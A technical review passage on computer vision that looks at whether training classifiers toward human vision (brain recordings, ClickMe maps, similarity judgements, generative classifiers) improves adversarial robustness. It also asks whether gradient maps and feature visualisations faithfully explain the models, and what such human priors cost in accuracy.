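Adversarial training uses no information about human vision except in the choice of Δ. Other researchers have supplied such information by training networks on brain recordings, on maps of which parts of a picture people find useful, or on people's judgements of which pictures are alike. Some have trained networks to model how images are distributed, since one theory of perception holds that the brain does this. None of these methods attacks the network during training, but if human-like vision makes networks robust, these networks should resist attacks anyway.

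A fair test needs a strong attack and an adversarially trained network for comparison.

### Training on brain recordings

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 networks both to classify pictures and to reproduce the responses of one region of the human brain. Brain scans cover too few pictures to train a classifier, so they used a second network to supply the missing responses.

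1. Train a predictor network on 8,859 photographs and the fMRI responses of a person who viewed them.
2. Freeze the predictor and use it to estimate the brain's response to each ImageNet training picture.
3. Give the classifier an extra output, and train it to minimise

loss on the label + α × ‖ extra output − estimated brain response ‖²

They repeated this for seven visual regions, from V1, which processes simple details, to the temporal-occipital region (TO), much later in the visual pathway. Under projected gradient descent attacks, all seven guided networks kept more of their accuracy than the unguided ones, and later regions generally helped more. Networks trained on the brain's responses to the wrong pictures gained nothing, so the benefit came from how the brain responds to particular images and not just from having an extra training task.

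The ordering of the regions also held under AutoAttack, so the gain is probably real, but its size is harder to judge. Shao, Ma and colleagues divide accuracy under attack by accuracy on unaltered images, so a network that falls from 80% to 40% gets the same score as one that falls from 60% to 30%. Their networks distinguish only 50 categories instead of the usual 1,000, which leaves an attacker fewer wrong answers to aim for. They did not use adversarial training for any of the 16 networks they compared. They also note that TO had the cleanest recordings, which may explain part of its lead.

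Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, asked why the guidance helps. One hypothesis concerns spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern repeats, or cycles, across an image. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout, and high frequencies carry the fine texture. Earlier experiments found that people recognise objects mainly from a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, called the human channel.

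The team attacked each network and measured how much of the successful perturbations' power fell in each frequency band. An attack limited in size concentrates on the frequencies that affect the network most, so this measurement shows which bands the network relies on. Across the seven guided networks and three controls, shifts in reliance were closely correlated with gains in robustness.

| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation between increased reliance and robustness gain |
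|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

They then tried to produce the robustness gain by changing only which frequencies the networks relied on. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the structure at every frequency outside a chosen band. This shifted the networks' reliance as intended, but networks biased towards the human channel became less robust than the baseline, and a stronger bias reduced robustness further. Biasing networks towards both the human channel and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness. A bias towards low frequencies alone gave at most a modest gain, although it shifted reliance much further than brain guidance had. The correlation of 0.98 was evidently not causal.

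This experiment attacked the models only with projected gradient descent, at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. A stronger attack might erase the modest gain but is unlikely to turn the losses into gains. Shao, Ren and colleagues suspect that guidance works by changing how the network arranges images internally, so that pictures of one category form a compact group, easy to separate from the others. They haven't established which features of that arrangement matter.

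The evidence from monkey recordings is weaker. In *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) aligned three stages of a small network with recordings from macaque V1, V4 and IT while training it to classify small pictures. The best of their three ways of measuring the match improved accuracy on 4 of 19 kinds of image damage (contrast changes, saturation, fog and frost), and the network classified only about 45% of unaltered images correctly. They did not test adversarial attacks, but they cite a 2022 study by Dapello and colleagues, who aligned the later layers of a larger network with IT recordings and reported better resistance to attacks.

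Jain and colleagues also note that, in earlier work, some gains from V1 recordings appeared even when researchers replaced the recordings with random data that had similar statistics. In their own experiment, shuffling the recordings significantly reduced accuracy on 9 of the 19 kinds of damage with the best method, but made no difference with another method. Controls like those of Shao, Ma and colleagues are therefore essential.

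### Training on what people find diagnostic

In a dataset called ClickMe, participants marked the parts of nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs that help to identify the object, such as animals' faces and cars' wheels. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, used these maps in a training method called the neural harmonizer. It adds a term that compares the network's input gradient with the human map at several levels of blur:

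loss on the label + λ × the sum over blur levels of ‖ z(gradient map)⁺ − z(human map)⁺ ‖

Here z rescales a map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. The term rewards the network for being sensitive in the places that people marked. Because of the rescaling, it does not directly reward small gradients.

The researchers measured *perturbation tolerance*, the average ℓ2 length of the smallest change they could find that altered a network's answer, and *adversarial alignment*, the correlation between that change and the human map. Across 283 existing networks, tolerance rose with ImageNet accuracy (correlation 0.70) while alignment fell (−0.53). More accurate networks needed larger changes to fool them, but those changes were in parts of the picture that people consider less important.

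Harmonised networks did well on both measures. A harmonised ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, and its ImageNet accuracy was 14% higher. Successful attacks on harmonised networks also matched the human maps better than those on any other network. The unit of tolerance is uncertain, because both values exceed 10 although the search was meant to cover lengths from 0.001 to 10. The ratio is more informative, and suggests that the harmonised network has about 61% of the adversarially trained network's tolerance.

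Even that figure probably overstates robustness. The attack took only three gradient steps at each length it tried, and a short search can miss smaller changes that would have worked. This seems to have happened, because the most accurate network, a large vision transformer with no adversarial training, had about the same measured tolerance as the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Linsley and colleagues found a similar pattern with ℓ∞ attacks and, in a very small check, with a slower and stronger attack. They did not use AutoAttack.

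The human maps also record where people look for evidence but not what they see there. An attack can add meaningless noise to a monkey's face and still score well on adversarial alignment. Linsley and colleagues argue that attacks on diagnostic features will affect people too and so will no longer be deceptive, but they did not show the attacked pictures to people.

Ganz and colleagues' experiment gives a better idea of what training on gradients can achieve, since their best ResNet-18 came close to adversarial training under an ℓ2 AutoAttack. However, its target directions came from a diffusion model and used no human data.

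### Fitting human judgements of similarity

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) uses a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. The researchers first adjusted a large vision model to imitate these choices. It matched people 61.7% of the time, close to the 66.7% ceiling set by people's disagreement with one another. They then used this model as a teacher, collecting its judgements on many sets of three ImageNet pictures and fine-tuning other models to reproduce them.

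On odd-one-out questions that compare broadly different categories, fine-tuning raised the models' agreement with people's majority choice from 36.1–57.4% to 65.7–68.6%. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar textures and colours, but after fine-tuning it placed them near other animals.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also report better robustness, with gains of up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A. This test uses natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, rather than images altered to fool a particular network. The models also performed better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images. These are useful gains in generalisation, but the main results include no gradient-based attack, so they don't show whether the models resist adversarial examples.

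There is little reason to expect much robustness from training a model to match human odd-one-out judgements. These judgements constrain the distances between whole photographs, whereas an attack exploits how quickly a model's output changes when thousands of pixels each change slightly. A model could arrange every photograph as people do and still react sharply to invisible changes in each one. There is some evidence that robustness makes models more human-like, since robust training brought CLIP closer to human similarity judgements on NIGHTS.

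### Generative and hybrid classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns only which label is most likely for a picture. A generative classifier learns how probable each picture is for each label, and chooses the label that fits best. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) report that Jaini, Clark and Geirhos found generative classifiers rely more on shape, make more human-like errors and are more sensitive to some visual illusions. But these models also differ from ordinary classifiers in design, size and training data. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite another study in which blurring an ordinary classifier's input reproduced part of the generative classifiers' advantage.

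To isolate the effect of the training objective, they used a single network design that can learn both tasks. The network gives each category y a score f_y(x), as usual, and these scores define two probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

p(x) is proportional to Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Suppose one picture gets scores of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and another gets 1 and −3. The network gives "cat" a probability of 98% in both cases, but its scores make the first picture itself about 55 times as probable as the second. Generative training uses this difference, which ordinary training ignores, by raising the probability of real images and lowering that of images the network generates.

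The researchers trained 11 versions with a mixing weight from 0 (purely discriminative, like an ordinary classifier) to 1 (purely generative), and compared them with people on six benchmarks. On every benchmark, a mixture matched people better than either extreme. The best weight was about 0.3 for agreement with ClickMe maps, 0.5 to 0.6 for most of the other benchmarks, and 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures.

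None of the six benchmarks includes an adversarial attack. The one that measures robustness uses distorted images and tests whether the network makes the same mistakes as people. In theory, this design should still give some resistance to attack if generative training learns the gradient of f_y accurately. That gradient is the direction that makes a picture more probable for category y, and it is closely related to the target that Ganz and colleagues took from a diffusion model. For ImageNet, however, the network receives compressed codes from a frozen image encoder instead of pixels, so an attacker could exploit weaknesses in the encoder, whatever the classifier has learned.

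### Which measures of human-likeness go with robustness?

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a general relationship between alignment with human vision and robustness across 144 existing models. They took each model's results on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares models with brain recordings and human behaviour and also includes "engineering" tests of accuracy, such as recognising blurred pictures. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at three small ℓ∞ budgets. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each benchmark group's average score explained.

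| Average score | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the relationships is statistically significant at a perturbation budget of 1/255, which is only a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet. A model's average resemblance to people therefore indicates almost nothing about its robustness.

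Some individual benchmarks did better and were positively correlated with robustness at the largest budget. Among the brain benchmarks, the correlation was strongest for one that measures how well a model predicts responses to natural textures in V2, an early visual area. Tests of whether a model classifies by shape or by texture also stayed positively correlated. Many behavioural benchmarks and several fMRI benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness at the two larger budgets. In contrast, *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* found that robust versions of one model matched fMRI responses better. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* reports that, of several measures of generalisation, only adversarial robustness predicted how well a model fits neural responses to naturalistic images. The answer evidently depends on the recordings, the images and the models.

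The correlations between benchmark scores and robustness also depend on the sample of models. In an earlier version of the study, with 118 models, Hoak and colleagues found that brain benchmarks had the more stable correlations with robustness as the budget grew, while engineering benchmarks varied widely. In the final version, with 26 more models and a different correlation measure, engineering benchmarks were the more stable group and brain benchmarks varied widely. The robust models also formed one tight cluster with similar benchmark scores. If most of them were adversarially trained, a benchmark could correlate with robustness because it picks out that training method, as happened with metamers. The human-channel experiment also shows that even a near-perfect correlation may not hold after an intervention.

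Hoak and colleagues also had to exclude seven models whose first layers imitate V1, because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. These models mask their gradients, which makes gradient-based attacks less effective. The researchers suspect that earlier claims overstated the models' robustness. Brain-inspired designs should therefore be tested as carefully as any other defence.

"Human-like" covers several properties, and a model can gain one without the others. In the hybrid networks, the mixture that best matched where people look was different from the one that best matched their uncertainty. Qian and colleagues found that adversarial training substantially changed how networks separate categories but brought them no closer to the monkeys.

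Robustness seems to come from changing how a network responds to small changes in pixels. Matching gradients to a diffusion model's does this directly, and brain guidance made the loss change more smoothly around each image. Smoothness doesn't fully explain this robustness, because brain-guided networks resisted attacks designed on another network better than equally smooth networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Similarity judgements constrain only how whole photographs relate to one another, and no comparable evidence links them to robustness. Adversarial training remains the better-tested route, and neither brain guidance nor the neural harmonizer has matched it under a strong attack.

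## Is an explanation that looks right to people true to the model?

An explanation of an image classifier is usually a picture, such as a heatmap over a photograph, an image synthesised to activate one unit, or a photograph altered so that the model labels it differently. The picture is pleasing if people recognise something in it and feel they understand the model. It is predictive if it helps them anticipate what the model will do with a new image, and faithful if it shows what the model's output depends on.

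An explanation can look right to people and help them predict a model's answers without being true to the model. Suppose a classifier identifies cats by a faint texture in the fur of their heads that people can't see. A heatmap that highlights a cat's head will look right to people. Someone who concludes that the classifier looks for ears and whiskers will predict its answers correctly on nearly every photograph, because the texture appears along with them. But the conclusion is false, and an attacker who alters only the texture can change the classifier's answer.

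Researchers long judged explanation methods by eye. Srinivas and colleagues note that this favoured striking maps that have little to do with the model's behaviour. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) cites experiments in which several popular methods produced much the same maps after the experimenters randomised the network's weights or its training labels. The raw input gradient, which looks worse, did change.

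### The argument from invisible features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that no method can make an ordinary classifier's explanations both readable and faithful. Their argument has four steps.

1. An ordinary classifier relies partly on patterns that people can't perceive, as the relabelled datasets showed.
2. A faithful explanation of that classifier must include those patterns.
3. People can't make sense of the patterns, so part of any faithful explanation will mean nothing to them.
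4. A method that adds a human prior, such as a preference for smooth pictures, makes the explanation readable by hiding that part.

They conclude that human priors have to enter during training.

A smoothness prior can hide the pattern a unit responds to. Suppose a unit reads four neighbouring pixels and outputs 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄, and we visualise it by finding the change of ℓ2 length 1 that raises its output most. A smoothness prior penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and a very strong one forces all four to change equally, so the visualisation doesn't show that the unit's weights alternate in sign.

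| Visualisation | Change to the four pixels | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | +0.67, −0.22, +0.67, −0.22 | 4.5 |
| Strong smoothness prior | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Stripes that the prior removed | +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | 4.0 |

The smooth picture suggests that the unit detects brightness, but the unit responds twice as strongly to fine stripes.

The smooth picture may still be predictive. If photographs vary with a standard deviation of 1 along the brightness direction and 0.1 along the stripe direction, brightness accounts for 96% of the variation in the unit's output. Someone who believes that the unit detects brightness will rarely be wrong about its response to a photograph, but won't foresee that an attacker can raise the output by 2 with stripes of length 0.5.

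The second step is the most open to challenge, because it requires a faithful explanation to be complete. "Brightness accounts for 96% of this unit's variation on photographs" is readable and true, as long as nobody treats it as a complete explanation. The argument therefore rules out complete readable explanations of ordinary classifiers, but not partial ones that state how much they leave out.

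It also gives only a necessary condition. Robust networks produce recognisable gradients and images without a smoothness prior, so the fourth step doesn't apply to them, but that doesn't show that their gradients are faithful.

### Changing the gradient without changing the answer

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves a classifier's probabilities unchanged:

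exp(f_cat + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(f_cat) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

But the gradient of the "cat" score changes from ∇f_cat to ∇f_cat + ∇g. If g is the sum of the pixels weighted by a drawing of a teapot, ∇g is that drawing. Every score's gradient then contains a teapot, although the classifier's answers and confidence are unchanged.

The teapot disappears if we take the gradient of the loss instead, because g cancels before we differentiate. Srinivas and Fleuret show that loss gradients can mislead too. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 to the loss changes it by at most 0.001, but can change the gradient by as much as 10 at each colour value. The gradient is still correct for infinitely small changes, but it doesn't show what any larger change will do.

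Both tricks work on robust networks too, so robustness alone doesn't guarantee a meaningful gradient. Adversarial training depends only on the loss. Putting teapots in a robust network's score gradients would leave its robust accuracy unchanged, and adding the ripple would raise its worst-case loss by at most 0.001.

Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain why trained networks' gradients have any structure. They interpreted a network's category scores as those of an implicit generative model, as in the hybrid networks described earlier. Under this interpretation, the gradient of a category's score points towards images more typical of that category. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, using ordinary training, a penalty on large gradients, a term that improves the implicit generative model, or a term that damages it.

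The test of the gradients set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average value and measured how much accuracy remained. Gradients from the network with the penalty and from the one with the improved generative model picked out unimportant pixels best. Even when the ordinary network was tested, these gradients predicted its behaviour better than its own did.

A gradient computed from another network can't contain anything specific to the network under test. It presumably succeeds because it locates the object, which matters to any accurate classifier, so it is predictive without being faithful. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients for interpretation, but if there is no alternative, they recommend using networks trained in these two ways. They did not test adversarially trained networks, but conjecture that adversarial training has effects similar to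 those of improving the implicit generative model.

### Do gradients mark the pixels that matter?

Shah and colleagues tested whether, in adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the smallest.

1. Rank each image's pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted category's score.
2. Keep the top k% of pixels, set the others to zero, and train a new network of the same design on the results.
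3. Do the same with the bottom k%.
4. Subtract the test accuracy of the network trained on the bottom pixels from that of the network trained on the top pixels.

A random ranking would give a difference of about zero. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad ImageNet categories, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning the pixels that the gradient ranked highest were less useful than those it ranked lowest. For robust networks the difference was positive, and it grew with the training budget. On photographed house numbers, small robust networks beat ordinary ones by roughly 10 to 30 points at k = 10%.

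This measures how useful the pixels are to a new network, which may differ from how the original network used them. The test may also favour robust networks. If a gradient traces a horse, the remaining pixels form the horse's outline, and the new network could learn from that outline alone.

To avoid this uncertainty, Shah and colleagues built images in which they knew which part determined the label. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which sets the label, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both labels. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their answers. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

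When the digit was always in the top block, the ordinary gradients were correct too. Shah and colleagues infer that an ordinary gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in *other* images, which they call feature leakage. They prove that this can happen in a simplified problem and illustrate it with inputs of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and gives the label, and the rest are zero. Ordinary networks had equally large gradients at all five positions. Networks trained to withstand an ℓ∞ change of 0.35 had a large gradient only at the position that held the label.

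They leave open how robustness reduces leakage, but a short calculation suggests one way. A classifier that adds up the first five numbers is always right, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions. An attacker who can move each number by up to 0.35 can shift the sum by 1.75, enough to reverse the answer. A robust classifier can ignore every value between −0.35 and 0.35 and add up only the amounts beyond those limits. The number that holds the label still has a size of at least 0.65 after an attack, so the answer stays correct. The gradient is zero at the four empty positions.

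The ordinary classifier's gradient still accurately describes what would change the output, since putting a small number in an empty position would change it. But it is misleading as a description of what produced the answer for this image. Robust training brings the two descriptions closer together, which is the best evidence so far that clean gradients are also more faithful, though the cases with a known answer are very simple.

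### Pictures of what a unit detects

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that a unit's feature visualisation shows something unrelated to its normal behaviour. If one unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts, the researchers add a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, and a new unit that copies the feather unit on photographs and the doughnut unit on synthetic images. The new unit detects feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut because the visualisation is a synthetic image.

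The small classifier told visualisations from photographs with 99.49% accuracy, because visualisations start from noise and never look much like photographs. When the researchers gave every unit in the last layer of the network Inception-V1 a misleading visualisation, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another method gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation, with no loss of accuracy.

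Because these tricks require someone to tamper with the network, Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception-V1. They compared its activations for photographs of a category with its activations for that category's visualisation. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for the visualisation differed from those for the category's photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated categories did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network apparently processes a visualisation of a cat and a photograph of a cat differently before classifying both as "cat", so the visualisation is a poor guide to how it processes photographs.

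Even a perfect visualisation gives only the images at which a unit's output is highest and lowest, and the outputs there. From these alone, we can guess that the output for any other image is halfway between the two, with an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For every network, there is another with the same highest and lowest points that gives quite different outputs for other images.

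Functions with a small known limit on how fast they change are a partial exception, because the limit makes it possible to tell whether an output is nearer the top or the bottom of its range. Adversarial training doesn't provide such a limit, since it limits change only near the training images. Randomised smoothing gives a limit that holds everywhere, but it is too loose to help. With σ = 0.5, a smoothed score can go from near 0 to near 1 over an ℓ2 distance of about 2, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

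The theorem concerns guarantees, so visualisations can still be useful in practice. The robust ResNet-50's synthetic images helped people in Zimmermann and colleagues' study, so they are evidently predictive to some degree. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses about a network, but not to confirm them.

### Can people predict where a feature will appear?

Tests like Zimmermann's are flawed because participants, who see strong and weak examples of what excites a unit, can often choose the right photograph by eliminating the one that resembles the weak examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision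 transformer. The order of the two networks reversed when their scores were measured from these baselines. The researchers did not measure a baseline for the robust ResNet-50, so part of its advantage may also come from elimination.

In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of six vision transformers and selected the features that mattered most to each model's predictions. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic visualisation, nine photographs that strongly excite the feature and heatmaps showing where it appears in them. They then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph, so they could not answer by eliminating a wrong photograph.

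The score depends on how the heatmap value at the click ranks among all the pixels. Let p be the share of pixels with lower values, and p₀ the same share for the heatmap's average value. For clicks above the average:

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

A click on an average spot scores 0.5, and one on the hottest spot scores 1. The correction matters because some features spread more widely than others. A click on a spot hotter than 90% of the pixels scores 0.9 if the average spot is hotter than 50% of them, but only 0.75 if the average spot is hotter than 80%.

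The table gives results from 228 participants, in per cent. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions, and two other models learned from category labels. The last two columns show how often each model matched people's judgements about which pictures are alike. Fine-grained judgements compare very similar pictures, and coarse-grained ones compare different kinds of object.

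| Model | Score for clicks | ImageNet accuracy | Fine-grained agreement | Coarse-grained agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labels | 86 | 78.9 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| ViT-S, labels | 80.3 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| DINOv3 | 80 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 80 | 85.1 | 40.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 84 | 86.8 | 41.9 |

People's scores rose with coarse-grained agreement (correlation 0.84, p = 0.04), but not with fine-grained agreement (−0.41) or accuracy (−0.48). Six models are very few for such comparisons. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues report a non-significant correlation of 0.71 for another set of coarse-grained judgements. The best predictor in that study was how tightly a feature's heatmap concentrates on one part of the image (0.91). A feature that responds to a beak is easier to point to than one that responds to half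 the scene.

That study also asked people to describe features in words and rate their confidence. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the six models compared, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least when describing them.

Comparing different models can't show whether training a model to agree with people makes its features easier to understand, so *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) compared DINOv2 with a version fine-tuned on the NIGHTS similarity judgements. The score for clicks rose from 71.2% to 86.8%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77%.

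Agreement with the fine-grained judgements in NIGHTS did not predict interpretability across the six models, but it ranged only from 83.5% to 87.8%, too narrow a range to show much. Fine-tuning raised DINOv2's agreement to 95.5%. It also made the features more concentrated, and this, rather than the higher agreement, may be why people found them more easily. The fine-tuned features also looked less rich and depended less on the surrounding scene, which could explain the lost accuracy.

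The clicks show that an explanation is predictive, but not that it is faithful. The "correct" location comes from a heatmap, itself an explanation method. The models ranked in broadly the same order with a different heatmap method, so the comparison doesn't depend on that choice. But a heatmap shows only where a feature responds, not what it responds to. If a feature responds to an invisible texture on a dog's nose, a person who thinks it detects noses will still click in the right place. None of the six models was adversarially trained, so the studies don't show whether robust models would do better.

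### Counterfactuals that borrow a robust network

The smallest change that makes an ordinary classifier give a photograph a new label is usually an adversarial perturbation, which is faithful to the classifier but which people can't interpret. Zaher and colleagues avoid this in their counterfactual images by using a robust network, but they say they aim to explain ordinary classifiers, not robust ones.

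Their method does show that the ordinary classifier gives the new label to the finished picture. If adding stripes to a picture of a horse changes the label from "horse" to "zebra", then all the changes to the picture together were enough to change the label, but the stripes alone may not have been. The image generator learned from real photographs and may add faint patterns typical of zebras along with the stripes, and the classifier may respond only to those patterns.

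The method's design also limits how much the picture can depend on the classifier. The classifier plays no part in building the first sequence of generated pictures, which runs from the original to the target category, and mostly determines how far along it to stop. The generator and the robust network largely determine what visibly changes along the sequence.

One could measure the classifier's share by applying the method to two classifiers that rely on different features, for example one trained to use shape and one trained to use texture. If the two sets of pictures look alike, their content comes mainly from the borrowed network and the generator. Testing whether the stripes matter would also require adding them without the other changes and checking whether the label still flips.

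## Should models be trained towards human priors?

Using a robust network to explain an ordinary classifier can make the explanations readable, but it doesn't change the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues would rather change it, and conclude that models will be both robust and interpretable only if researchers explicitly build human priors into training. Whether that is worth doing depends on what the classifier is for and how well current priors describe human perception.

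### Why give a model human priors?

"Cat" is a human category, so if everyone who looks at a picture sees a cat, no hidden fact could make it a dog. A classifier that answers "dog" is wrong, even if the evidence it relied on usually predicts the label well.

In the lecture *Are All Features Created Equal?*, Mądry renames the classes "tap" and "toc" and treats the pictures as meaningless to show what the labels leave out. Someone who had to tell taps from tocs would use any pattern that worked, as an ordinary network does, so people have to add the preference for ears over faint textures. Mądry accordingly describes the attacker in adversarial training as a "(human) critic".

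People who rely on a classifier also need to know when it will fail, and they naturally guess from what they find hard themselves. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people and models classified photographs at several levels of distortion. One person's mistake on a picture predicted other people's answers better than it predicted any model's answers. People's sense of which pictures are hard is therefore a poor guide to a model's errors, and a model that used human features should be easier to supervise.

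The interpretability argument is narrower. Mądry sees "no hope for interpretable models without intervention at training time". As the discussion of faithfulness showed, this holds for complete explanations, but a partial explanation of an ordinary classifier can be both readable and true. The argument is strong for anyone who must rule out hidden dependencies, because they need a complete explanation.

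### What discarding invisible features costs

Ilyas and colleagues point out that non-robust features can matter as much as robust ones in ordinary supervised learning. Their relabelled datasets relied on patterns that an attack had strengthened, but a comment by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer describes evidence that doesn't require an attack. Researchers filtered ImageNet photographs to leave only the finest detail, then trained and tested networks on the results. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, but the networks reached 50% accuracy over 1,000 categories.

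Networks that give up such patterns usually become less accurate. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary ones.

| ImageNet classifiers | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary | 91.0% | not reported |
| Median ordinary | 82.6% | not reported |
| Most robust | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Average of the 30 robust | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, with results ranging from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 20.5. On CIFAR-100, the average loss was 14.0 points among the ten models for which Bunzel had the accuracy of an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

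The 62.1% may be slightly too high. The most robust ImageNet model uses MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 model with the same technique scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench now lists its best known robust accuracy as 73.10% because an adapted attack lowered it further. This is below the 73.71% of the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained.

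More computation improves adversarial training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images and reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. But in their tests on a smaller network, accuracy on unaltered images still traded off against accuracy under attack. Fine-tuning against one-step attacks gave 75.0% on unaltered images and 50.6% under attack, while fine-tuning against three-step attacks gave 73.0% and 52.5%.

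Robust models lose accuracy partly because they give up useful features that people can't see, and partly because adversarial training is harder and needs more data. The average accuracy of newly published robust ImageNet models on unaltered images rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, and some of the remaining gap may close too.

Whether the cost is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. Take the average robust model, and suppose that an ordinary network of the same design gets every attacked image wrong. If a share q of all images comes from an attacker, the two make equally many errors when

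(1 − q) × 8.5 = q × 46.7

This gives q ≈ 15%. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, q falls to about 2%. Judged on accuracy alone, adversarial training is not worthwhile for sorting holiday photographs, where almost nobody attacks.

The drawbacks of other human priors depend on the task. Colin and colleagues cite evidence that training on human similarity judgements makes a model better at finding similar images but may make it worse at classifying them. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), larger models, longer training, and stronger data augmentation and regularisation usually improved classification, but all four lowered agreement with people's perceptual judgements.

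### Copying people's mistakes

Human perception is also a flawed model to copy. People misread blurred and noisy pictures, and researchers sometimes score a model by whether it fails on the same ones. The usual measure, error consistency, corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Let p and h be the shares of pictures that the model and the person get right, and count them as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. Then:

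expected agreement = p·h + (1 − p)(1 − h)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A perfect model agrees with people exactly as often as people are right. This is also the agreement expected by chance, so the model's error consistency with people is zero. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) calculates the best possible combinations of accuracy and error consistency on a standard set of distorted pictures. The highest attainable error consistency is 0.674, and a model can reach it only with an accuracy of about 67%.

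The researchers argue that the conflict doesn't come only from the formula, because a machine with superhuman accuracy is "bound to use features that humans do not use". That is likely, but it doesn't follow from accuracy alone. Suppose eleven people each answer a two-way question correctly 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority answer is right 92% of the time, although nobody has used a new feature. Real people's mistakes overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but a model could still beat individuals partly by using the same features more reliably.

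### Does an ℓp ball describe what people see?

The argument for adversarial training as a human prior tacitly assumes that people disregard the changes within the norm ball around a photograph. By the standard of Tramèr and colleagues, a distance measure that fully justified this assumption would have to always put images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels.

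Pixel norms don't match human judgments of whether an image's content has changed. Replacing the bird in one goldfinch photograph with a pineapple moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 19. Brightening the original by 17 levels out of 255, at 224 by 224 pixels, moves it about 26, even though it still shows a goldfinch. A budget above 19 trains the network to call the pineapple a goldfinch, but a budget below 26 leaves it free to misclassify the brighter bird, so no budget handles both correctly.

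A distance that passed the test would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, so a human prior of this kind can only be approximate, with an error that depends on the budget.

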